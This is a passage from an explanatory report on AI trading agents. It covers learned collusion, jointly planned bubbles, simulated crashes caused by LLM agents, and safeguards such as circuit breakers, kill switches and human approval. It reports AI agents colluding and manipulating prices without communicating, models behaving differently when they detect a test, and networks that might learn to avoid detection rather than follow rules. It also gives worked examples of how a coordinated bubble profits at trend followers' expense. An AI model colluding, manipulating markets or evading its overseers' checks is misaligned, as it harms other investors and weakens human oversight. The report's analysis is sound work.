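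The price trigger also needs many information-insensitive investors. If there are few, the market maker sets prices mainly by inferring the speculators' information from the total orders. The speculators must then trade cautiously to hide their information, so noise traders cause most price movements. In these markets, the agents learned over-pruning instead of punishment, even when there was little noise trading.

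### Planning a bubble together

The agents in these experiments are reactive, meaning they change an estimate only after trying an action and seeing the result. A planning agent can also predict how its actions will change the market, so it can compare sequences of trades before it places the first order.

Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes a second study with Goldstein and Ji, in which a few informed speculators with planning abilities trade alongside positive-feedback traders. Arbitrageurs also trade, but constraints limit how far they can correct the price. De Long and colleagues had already shown in a 1990 model that informed traders may buy early to draw in trend followers. The new study examines whether a few large AI traders can learn to build and end a bubble together.

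An example shows why agents with longer horizons might want to push up a price before selling to trend followers. Suppose a share is worth $100, and its price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares that speculators and trend followers hold between them. Everyone who trades in the same round gets the same price. For every dollar the price rises in one round, trend followers buy 1,500 shares in the next. Two speculators buy 5,000 shares each, which pushes the price to $110. In the next round, trend followers buy 15,000 shares while the speculators sell all of theirs, and the price rises to $115. Each speculator makes $5 a share, or $25,000. When the price returns to $100, the trend followers lose $15 a share.

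A speculator who tried this alone would push the price up by only $5 and make $12,500. In this example, the strategy is profitable only if trend followers buy more than 1,000 shares for every dollar the price rises. If they bought only 800, the two speculators would buy at $110 and have to sell at $108. Similarly, the agents in the study's simulations settled on creating and exploiting bubbles when feedback trading was strong.

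Dou identifies two obstacles that make a joint bubble harder to sustain than an ordinary cartel. One is time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that looks good at the start stops being attractive later. Suppose the two speculators had planned to hold their shares for another round. If one sold during the second round while the other kept to the plan, the seller would get $120 a share instead of the $115 they would get by selling together. The larger the bubble, the more each can gain by selling first.

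The other obstacle is that speculators can do little to punish a cheat. A cartel can punish one by taking away the profits of future cooperation. But if a speculator fails to help build the bubble, the price may stay close to the share's value. The others then have no large bubble to burst, so they can take little away from the cheat.

The planning agents overcame both obstacles without communicating. They learned what Dou calls compounded price triggers, a more elaborate version of the punishments in the first study. In Goldstein's example, an asset's value first undergoes a real rise. The agents buy together and push the price above the new value, then sell until it falls back to that value. Goldstein (2026) calls this fall "crash-like" in slides for a European Central Bank forum. Reactive Q-learners did not trade this way. The planning agents can also do the reverse, pushing the price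 below the asset's value and profiting from the recovery.

The two kinds of coordination distort prices in opposite directions. Speculators who use price triggers trade too little, so the price responds too weakly to news. Planners trade too much at first, so the price overshoots and then falls sharply. A regulator that looked only for unusually calm prices, or only for unusually volatile ones, would miss one of the two.

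The trend followers in this market trade by a fixed rule and keep losing money. Real ones might run out of money or learn to stop trading this way. But some LLM agents already behave as the strategy requires, including those in Ouyang and Sui's market and the trend followers on Barton and colleagues' platform. If owners replace such agents as quickly as they fail, planners could keep finding traders to exploit.

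### Do real markets repeat so neatly?

The agents in the first study needed between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. An agent trading once a second during US market hours would take more than three years to reach the lower figure and more than 8,000 years to reach the upper one. At one trade per millisecond, the lower figure would take less than a day and the upper one about eight and a half years. Yang doubts that firms train for so long, and points out that market conditions change from one period to the next.

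Firms could train their agents in a simulator, but they would also have to simulate their rivals. An agent that had learned to hold back against copies of itself might lose money to a real rival that had learned to compete. Dou and colleagues found that collusion persisted even when the two agents had different learning rates, but those agents had trained together.

Another doubt concerns the number of traders. When Dou and colleagues raised the number of speculators from two to nine in the low-noise market, the extra profit shrank once there were at least four, and prices became more accurate. Their theory predicts that nine competing speculators would move the price 90% of the way to the asset's value, compared with 67% for two. In the high-noise market, they report that the agents' share of the possible cartel gain rose as more joined, contrary to their theory, though prices still became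 more accurate.

Newcomers can also take advantage of a cartel. In the first example, a third trader who knew that the contract was worth $112 could buy 3,000 contracts after the cartel had pushed the price to $106. The purchase would raise the price to $109, earn the trader $9,000 and reduce the cartel's profit. Goldstein expects humans to keep an advantage over AI traders in many cases, because they may have information that the algorithms lack. People with such information could break up a cartel if they got it in time and had enough money.

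Some of the study's assumptions make cheating unusually easy to detect. Both speculators know the asset's exact value, and that value is public by the next period, so they can compare the last price with what it should have been. Nobody ever learns the exact value of an ordinary share, so a trader who sees its price jump can't easily tell whether a rival has cheated or has learned something new. An option in its last hours fits the model much better because it soon pays a definite amount.

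It is unclear whether more advanced learning algorithms would make markets safer. They could prevent over-pruning, in which an agent abandons a good strategy after a few losses, but they could also make punishment within a cartel more effective. When Dou and colleagues let their agents remember more past prices and orders, the price-trigger cartel became stronger. Similarly, in the planning study, agents that planned built bubbles and reactive agents did not. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) puts deep reinforcement-learning traders in a market where their own orders move prices.

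Competition might not lead every firm to adopt a careful learner, either. In noisy markets, an agent with a low learning rate did very well against a rival with a high one, but if both had low rates, both earned less. Dou and colleagues also tested agents that could choose their own learning rates, and these tended to settle on high rates together, in effect colluding to learn badly. Human developers who only see their own agent's results might still switch to a better algorithm and end the collusion.

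Goldstein argues that doubts about whether laboratory results apply to the real world are much less serious for AI than for people. Human subjects may behave differently in an experiment than in the real world because they know they are in one, whereas AI agents "do not know the difference between the two". This argument is good when applied to a Q-learner, which works only from the numbers in its table, but weaker when applied to LLM agents, because several that Saxena and colleagues tested recognised the original experiment.

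Goldstein's argument also leaves out the other reason an experiment can mislead, which is that the real environment may differ from the simulated one. A Q-learner's strategy depends entirely on its environment and how it learns. Dou and colleagues' agents switched from punishment to over-pruning when the researchers increased the noise, and stopped colluding through punishment when the previous price was hidden from them. The same code could therefore behave very differently on a real exchange, even though it can't distinguish an experiment from real trading.

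Some evidence that algorithms can reduce competition comes from German petrol stations, where research cited by Dou and colleagues linked pricing algorithms to higher prices. But petrol stations can see each other's prices and usually have only a few local rivals, so colluding is easier for them than for most traders. The experiments show that independent agents can learn to collude and manipulate prices, but not how often this happens in financial markets.

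The danger is most plausible where a few fast firms trade the same short-lived contracts thousands of times a day, and least plausible for private investors' agents at Robinhood, whose accounts are too small to move a price much on their own. Thousands of these agents could move prices together, and Dou and colleagues compare reliance on similar AI models to a cartel that coordinates through a shared supplier. But each agent would have to learn that holding back was more profitable than trading on its information.

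### Which long horizons help?

Dou and colleagues' first study measures one harm of longer horizons but leaves out their main benefit, which is that a patient agent can hold an underpriced asset until its price recovers. Each contract in the study pays out its full value at the end of the period, so no speculator needs to wait longer than that. The finding that longer horizons make prices less accurate therefore can't be applied directly to shares, which may stay mispriced for months.

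Patient investors could also stop the bubble in the planning example, where the two speculators buy at $110 and sell to trend followers at $115. If investors who know the share is worth $100 sell 6,000 shares in the second round, the price is $109 instead, and the speculators lose $1 a share. The speculators break even if these investors sell 5,000 shares, so the investors do not have to match all 15,000 that the trend followers buy.

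Besides a high discount factor, these investors need shares they own or can borrow, and they must avoid the client withdrawals and margin calls that can end a good trade too early. A margin call at $115 would force an agent that had sold borrowed shares to buy them back, which would inflate the bubble further.

A longer horizon becomes harmful when an agent is large enough to move prices and repeatedly trades against the same few rivals, because it can then profit by holding back or by planning a bubble with them. A small investor's agent has almost no opportunity to manipulate prices, so a discount factor of 0.999 mainly gives it more reason to wait for a mispricing to end.

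Making every agent short-sighted to prevent collusion would create other problems. In the two-speculator example, a discount factor below about 0.53 removes the reason to hold back, but it also shortens an agent's effective horizon to about two steps. Such an agent would give too little weight to the later profits that justify today's trading costs, and to the value of keeping spare borrowing capacity for a crash. In a noisy market, the agent could still learn to be too cautious.

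The horizon that makes collusion possible can also be very short in clock time. Dou and colleagues' most patient agents looked about 20 periods ahead, which would be 20 seconds for a firm that trades once a second. That firm's agent meets its rivals often enough to learn how to punish them within a morning, while a pension fund's agent that trades monthly and plans for 20 years may have no opportunity to collude.

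## What can agent designers, exchanges and regulators do?

Designers can change an agent's reward, its training or the limits on its orders. Exchanges can change how they match those orders, and regulators can require designers, brokers and exchanges to act. Some of these measures protect only the agent's owner, and a few can make a falling market fall faster.

### Rewards that count risk and price impact

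An agent that maximises expected profit can ruin its owner, so designers often subtract a penalty for risk. Suppose an agent invests a fraction x of its owner's money in a share. It expects a return of m over the next step, with volatility s, and the owner's aversion to risk is γ, as in Merton's formula. The agent's own buying raises the average price it pays by a fraction i × x. Its average reward could then be:

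m × x − (γ/2) × s² × x² − i × x²

The first term is the expected profit, the second is the penalty for risk and the third is the cost of the agent's own price impact. Doubling the investment doubles the first term but quadruples the other two, so at some point buying more lowers the reward. The reward is highest when:

x = m / (γ × s² + 2i)

If m is 0.5%, s is 5% and γ is 4, an agent too small to move the price should invest half its money. If a larger agent would raise the average price by 0.25% by investing all its money, it should invest only a third. Without the penalty for risk, the larger agent would invest everything.

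A learning agent has no values for m or s in advance, so its designer can instead give it a reward of p − (γ/2) × p² after each step, where p is the profit from that step, after costs, as a fraction of the account. Over many short steps, this teaches the agent nearly the same trade-off. Another option, the differential Sharpe ratio, rewards the agent for how much each new return improves its running Sharpe ratio.

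Both methods treat an unusually large gain as risk. A designer who cares only about losses can penalise drawdown, the fall in an account's value from its highest point so far. An account that grows from $100 to $120 and then drops to $90 has a drawdown of 25%.

A penalty can only teach an agent about risks that appear in its training. With γ at 4, the strategy that gains 1% in most months but has a 2% chance each month of losing 60% has an average reward of −1.7% a month, so an agent that has been through enough crashes will avoid it. But an agent trained on one year of data has a 78% chance of seeing no crash, in which case it would receive a reward of 0.98% every month and learn to prefer the strategy. Designers can add artificial crashes to the training data, but they have to guess how often crashes should occur.

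A drawdown penalty can also train an agent to sell after a loss. This may suit the agent's owner, but if many agents learn to do it, they will sell during the same fall in prices.

### Costs that fall on other people

The fund in the earlier example holds $100 million of shares at a leverage of ten. If an agent sells $1 million of the same shares and lowers their price by 0.05%, this costs the agent's owner only about $250, because the price falls gradually during the sale. The fund loses $50,000 and has to sell $450,000 of shares to bring its leverage back to ten. A reward that accounts for the agent's own price impact includes the $250, but not the fund's loss or forced sale.

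Part of the fund's loss is a gain for whoever buys the shares at a lower price. But the forced sale can also push other investors past their own limits, and their losses are not counted in the profit of the agent's owner. A longer reward horizon would not change this, because the losses would still fall on other people. A very large pension fund that holds shares across the whole market is a partial exception, since it bears some of the harm its own agent causes.

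A designer could include other people's losses in an agent's reward. In her April letter to Parliament, Breeden wrote that the Bank of England's simulations could explore how agents' objectives should take account of public policy. But an agent can't see how much other investors have borrowed, and an owner who gives up profit to protect them will earn less than rivals who don't. A tax on harmful trades would spread the cost fairly, but regulators would struggle to set it because the same sale may be harmless on a calm day and start a chain of margin calls on a bad one.

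### Training and testing before an agent trades

In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) considered what firms should do before they let neural networks trade. Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. He imagined a network called Flo that makes money by predicting what other traders will do. Flo might learn that unstable markets offer the biggest profits and learn to make shocks worse, and nobody would notice on ordinary days.

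Hall wants firms to test such networks in artificial markets alongside other learning agents, where this behaviour could appear. He also wants stress tests that search for failures. A tiny change in prices might switch a trading network from "buy" to "strong sell", just as a change too small for people to see made an image-recognition network confidently classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon. Firms would have to repeat the tests, because a network that keeps learning can forget earlier lessons, and other agents can influence what it learns.

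Hall's most unusual proposal is to train trading networks on the regulators' rule book. The AI company Anthropic has trained language models to follow a written "constitution", and Hall thinks a similar method might work for market rules. Firms would then need to check whether the network has learned to follow the rules or only to avoid detection.

Hall also describes a less risky approach, which he understood some firms were already using in 2024. They let a neural network search for useful signals, then build those signals into a simpler algorithm whose behaviour they can predict. The algorithm is less flexible than the network, but people can inspect its strategy before it trades.

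An artificial market is a good test only if it resembles the real one. Dou and colleagues' agents learned completely different strategies when the amount of noise trading changed, so a firm could easily test its agent under the wrong conditions. Brunnermeier adds that some advanced models have behaved differently when given signs that they were being tested. Researchers designed those experiments to provoke such behaviour, so the results do not show how common it is, but they are a reason to put less trust in a passed test.

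Market-abuse rules forbid manipulation, but an agent that sells after bad news is not manipulating anyone. Thousands of agents could therefore follow every rule and still cause a crash by selling together.

### Limits that the model cannot override

Because tests can miss dangerous behaviour, firms can also restrict an agent with ordinary software that checks its orders without consulting the model. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) looked for such limits in 15 LLM trading systems designed by researchers, and rated each on whether it could anticipate a crash, react quickly, contain losses and recover afterwards. No design earned full marks on any of these criteria, and 39 of the 60 ratings were the lowest possible.

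None of the 15 papers describes a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model to respond. TradingAgents, the most popular of the systems, took more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration.

Seven of the 15 teams had released their code, and Wang and Saxena checked it with the help of an AI model. None of it enforced a stop-loss or a limit on position size outside the LLM. In one release, the only stop-loss was a number that the LLM filled in when it wrote its report. Another, QuantAgent, lacked the risk-control agent and the stop-loss described in its paper.

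The seven releases are research prototypes, and none contains code for sending orders to a broker. A company that turned one into a product could add the missing limits, and brokers may impose their own. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of what trading firms use, though they are good evidence of what researchers publish.

### How halts and loss limits performed in a simulation

To estimate what missing limits might cost, Wang and Saxena first measured how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade. They gave each model 300 shares and showed it 108 market situations, three times each. When the situation included a false headline about an accounting investigation, DeepSeek and Gemini always sold and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they usually sold all 300 shares.

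Without the headline, the models behaved differently from each other. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen 6% and its position was already losing money. Gemini sometimes sold in that situation too, but often bought after a fall if its position was new.

Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in a share worth $100. Each agent held 300 shares, made a decision every four minutes and followed one model's measured behaviour. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100. The researchers tested the false headline, a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, and a sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes. The larger sale caused a crash about as deep as the one in 2010.

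They also tested three safeguards. An automatic halt froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price fell unusually far within a minute. Hard limits capped each agent at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full position. A source check let agents act on a headline only if a second source confirmed it. The table shows how far the price fell on average with 400 DeepSeek agents.

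| | False headline | Smaller sale | Larger sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Agents with a source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Agents with hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Agents with an automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with a halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The automatic halt worked best because it reacted to price moves, whatever their cause. The source check stopped the false headline completely but did nothing when agents sold because the price was falling.

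These safeguards also helped the agents' owners. In the larger crash, owners of the 400 unrestricted DeepSeek agents ended up 6.9% worse off than someone who had kept their shares, because the agents sold near the bottom. In this case, owners would have a selfish reason to install a limit that also protects the market.

The design of the limit matters. When Wang and Saxena replaced the hard limits with stop-loss orders, which sold an agent's shares after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 tests. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past the 3% threshold. Barton and colleagues had found that a similar rule would have improved their agents' results, but those agents traded practice money, so their sales could not have moved the price. A stop-loss that seems to work well in a test of one agent can therefore cause a crash if hundreds use it.

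The automatic halt also interrupted trading when there was no shock, because the agents' own trades set it off. This happened an average of 0.6 times an hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. A less sensitive halt reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5, and the safeguards still prevented most of the damage.

Faster agents would not have solved the problem. When the DeepSeek agents made a decision every minute instead of every four, the larger sale led to a 36% fall, because they began selling earlier.

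The simulation probably exaggerates how easily today's agents could crash a market. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough to cause a crash after the false headline. Wang and Saxena point out that this is about 1% of the agent accounts at Robinhood. But each simulated agent holds $30,000 of one company's stock, while the average account at Robinhood held about $1,000 in July. The 1,500 simulated agents would hold $45 million in total, while 1,500 average accounts would hold about $1.5 million.

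Giving each agent its own decision interval of between one and ten minutes also reduced the share of false-headline tests in which 400 agents caused a crash, from 100% to 13%. With 600 agents, however, the share was 97%.

The halts also worked partly because the simulation always included buyers for cheap shares. In August 2007 and May 2010, many of the usual buyers withdrew. If the buyers were AI agents with the same automatic halt, a sharp fall could stop them from buying just when buyers were needed.

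### Circuit breakers

Exchanges already stop trading when prices move too far. In the US, a market-wide circuit breaker pauses all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. A fall of 13% causes another pause, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The pauses give people time to find out what happened, add money to their accounts and decide whether to buy.

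The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the Covid-19 pandemic. On three of those days, the index closed lower than at the pause, but it never reached the 13% limit. This is consistent with the pauses calming the market, though nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without them.

China had a much worse experience with circuit breakers in January 2016. Its new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move and closed the market for the day after 7%. On 7 January, the market reached both limits within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. Many observers blamed a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt traps them and so make the halt more likely. The two limits were also very close together, so the episode is stronger evidence against that design than against circuit breakers in general.

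A second US system, Limit Up-Limit Down, applies to individual shares. Shares in large companies normally can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

This system can fail to stop a fall that takes several minutes. Suppose a share drops steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. By the end, the five-minute average has fallen to $96.80, which puts the lower limit at $91.96, so the price has fallen 8% without reaching the limit. Wang and Saxena found the same problem in their simulation. A false headline did not trigger the exchange pause in any of 300 tests, because the agents' orders arrived over about four minutes. The larger sale did trigger the pause, which reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%, but the fall without agents was only 9.2%.

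Pausing trading in some shares can also disrupt trading in others. On 24 August 2015, Limit Up-Limit Down paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they owned. Arbitrage traders would normally have closed this gap, but doing so was risky while they could not trade some of those shares.

In a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's Jackson Hole symposium in August 2026, Brunnermeier accepts that circuit breakers have helped to contain flash crashes, but he expects AI traders to exploit them. An agent could learn to sell just before a halt, to cause one so that its rivals can't trade, or to prepare for the auction that restarts the market. The paper explores an extreme scenario in which AI agents can predict people but people can't predict the agents. Brunnermeier offers no experiments in which agents exploit halts, though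 the planning agents in Dou's study show that learning traders can find complicated ways to profit from a market's rules and its other participants.

### Trading in batches

Most exchanges match orders continuously, so the first order to arrive gets the best price. Suppose a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at $100.01 when news raises their value to $100.10. The fastest trader buys them all and makes $90, even if others were only a millionth of a second slower. Market makers widen their spreads to cover such losses, which raises trading costs for everyone.

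In 2015, Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short time, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then carry out all the trades at a single price. In the example, several fast traders would have time to bid for the 1,000 shares. They would push the price up to about $100.10, so the market maker would lose little or nothing.

Their evidence came from gaps between the price of E-mini futures and that of a fund tracking the same index. A typical opportunity to profit from such a gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and seven in 2011. Faster technology had changed who won the race to trade on these gaps, but the profit from each one had hardly changed. Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill later studied the London Stock Exchange and estimated that such races made up about a fifth of trading in large UK shares, and that ending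 them would reduce the cost of liquidity by 17%.

These studies are good evidence that speed races cost other investors money, but they do not show that batch auctions would prevent a crash. An auction every tenth of a second would make no difference to LLM agents that take four minutes to decide. Even an auction every five minutes would not reduce the number of sellers, although it might give more buyers time to respond.

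Brunnermeier recommends batch auctions for another reason. Combined with random auction times and less detailed public data, they could make it harder for AI traders to identify a rival that had broken a cartel and punish it quickly. But Dou and colleagues' simulated market worked like a batch auction, with one price for all orders in each period, and the agents still learned to punish each other. Their extra profits disappeared only when they could not see the previous price. Hiding recent prices on a real exchange would also make it harder for other investors to value what they own.

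### Separate markets for slow and fast traders

Brunnermeier's main proposal is to divide trading between two venues, one for slow, simple orders and one for fast orders, where AI agents would dominate. If something went wrong in the fast market, people could keep trading in the slow one. He compares this to the watertight compartments in a ship, which take up space on every voyage but can stop a leak from sinking it. The slow market would also keep human traders in practice, so that they could take over in an emergency.

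Dividing the market would reduce liquidity in each part, so the same order would move the price further. Investors would get worse prices every day in return for protection against a rare disaster.

The two markets would also need a connection. If a share cost $80 in the fast market and $95 in the slow one, anyone with access to both would buy it in the fast market and sell it in the slow one, which would spread the crash by pushing down the slow market's price. Blocking these trades would protect the slow market but leave sellers in the fast market with fewer buyers. A similar break between markets may have deepened the 2010 crash.

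Speed may also be the wrong way to separate AI agents from people. The agents in Wang and Saxena's simulation took four minutes to make each decision, so they could qualify for the slow market. Keeping them out would require a rule about who or what chose each trade, and an owner could evade that rule by approving all of the agent's suggestions with one click each.

### Kill switches and human approval

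A kill switch can stop a single agent, all the agents at one firm or AI trading across an entire market. Hall considers both a kill switch and human supervision necessary for any trading network. In her June speech, Breeden asked whether regulators might need something similar for a whole market, in case faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

Brunnermeier argues that a market-wide kill switch could cause more chaos than it prevents. Suppose an algorithm has bought $10 million of shares and is about to sell futures to protect itself against a fall. If the switch stops it between the two trades, the shares are left unprotected. Many firms could be in this situation at once, and some would face margin calls while unable to trade to reduce their positions. Algorithmic market makers would also stop posting bids and asks, so people who wanted to sell would find very few buyers.

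Wang and Saxena's results are consistent with this argument. Their automatic halt stopped agents that were all selling, while the traders who bought cheap shares continued. A switch that also turned off market makers could have the opposite effect. A useful kill switch therefore has to distinguish agents that take liquidity from those that supply it, which is hard to do in a few seconds. Brunnermeier thinks a separate slow market would make the switch more credible, because essential trading could move there.

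Another way to keep control is to require a person to approve large trades. Agents can do a lot of damage unsupervised if too few trades need approval, but people stop paying attention and accept everything if they have to approve too many. Brunnermeier points out that a person who can't understand an agent's reasons approves its trades blindly, so the rule creates someone to blame without giving anyone real control. Breeden thinks it is unrealistic to have a person check every action an agent takes.

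Brunnermeier would also change the law on collusion, because AI traders can cooperate without sending messages or having any intention that a court could recognise. He suggests that regulators could hold firms responsible for the results and make them prove that they did not collude. A firm whose agent had simply become too cautious after some unlucky losses might then have to defend itself against an accusation of collusion.

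### Rules already in force

Existing laws on algorithmic trading generally apply whatever technology a firm uses, so they also cover AI agents. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. In the EU, a regulation called RTS 6 requires firms that use trading algorithms to check orders before sending them and to have a kill function that can cancel any or all unexecuted orders. Wang and Saxena argue that the LLM systems they studied fall short of the standards these rules set for conventional algorithms.

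The failure at the US broker Knight Capital, which predates LLM agents, shows why such checks matter. On 1 August 2012, its faulty software sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. Rule 15c3-5 was already in force, but it had not ensured that Knight installed adequate controls. The SEC later fined the company $12 million for breaking the rule.

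These laws are also much better at stopping one large mistake than many small ones. If 400 agents each sell $30,000 of a share, every order will pass a check designed to catch a broker about to lose millions. A broker with thousands of customers' agents can see their combined orders, so it could slow them down when too many agents were selling the same share, much like the cap that reduced market-wide falls in Kohli's simulation. But agents at other brokers could still sell, so customers might move to a broker without a cap.

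The UK has no separate law for AI trading. In April, Breeden described its approach as "technology-agnostic", which means firms and their managers are responsible for following the same rules whether a person, a fixed algorithm or an AI agent places the trade. The Bank's 2023 principles on how banks should manage the risks of their models include points specific to AI.

UK regulators also have powers over companies that supply essential services to many financial firms. These powers could apply to an AI company whose failure would threaten the financial system. A parliamentary committee wanted the Treasury to bring the major AI and cloud companies under this regime by the end of 2026. In April, Breeden wrote that officials were still collecting evidence to choose the first companies. The powers deal mainly with service failures, such as an outage that leaves thousands of agents unable to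 trade. They would be less useful against a model that keeps working but leads every agent to make the same bad decision.

### Open questions and studies

Officials' statements about AI trading agents in 2026 were mostly warnings, questions and research plans, not new rules. In June, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair a letter with 13 questions about AI agents at registered brokers. According to Wang and Saxena, the letter raised concerns about herding and correlated trading decisions. It can put pressure on the SEC, but it does not change what brokers must do.

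In a speech the same month, Breeden said that regulators had not designed their rules with autonomous agents in mind and should keep asking whether those rules were sufficient. She raised a market-wide kill switch and agents with public-policy objectives as ideas to investigate, not as proposed rules.

The parliamentary committee had also called for AI-specific stress tests, and Breeden agreed in her April letter that they are valuable. The Bank plans to include AI scenarios in its wider programme of stress tests and in tests of how firms would cope with cyberattacks and technical failures. Those tests can show how several institutions would react to each other, which a firm can't learn by testing its own agent in isolation.

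Hall publicly expressed more concern over the following year. In October 2025, he told the committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The warning was about what could happen, so it does not contradict his earlier statement.

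Later that month, the Financial Policy Committee reached a similar conclusion. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee thought the use of AI agents was still limited in the most important parts of the financial system. But it wanted safeguards to grow as firms gave agents more authority, and it warned that agents could cause problems together even if each did what its owner intended. It also listed basic unresolved legal questions, including who should compensate a customer when an agent makes a bad transaction.

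A survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in October, shows how much authority UK financial firms had given their agents.

| What the agents can do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The survey covers every use of agents in financial services, so the share of firms that let agents trade is probably lower than these figures. But 46% is already a large share of firms to have agents that can act at all, and a firm could move an agent to the next level by changing its permissions.

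The most relevant official research is *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026), which the Bank for International Settlements, owned by central banks, launched in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The researchers are building a simulated market in which LLM agents manage portfolios, and will compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. They want to find out when the LLM agents make similar decisions and what makes this more or less likely. Breeden said the work could also test possible remedies. The project could show whether LLM agents behave more alike than the systems they might replace, a comparison that most experiments on herding and shared models lack. But it focuses on how managers divide money between investments, so its results may not apply to market makers or to crashes that last only a few minutes.
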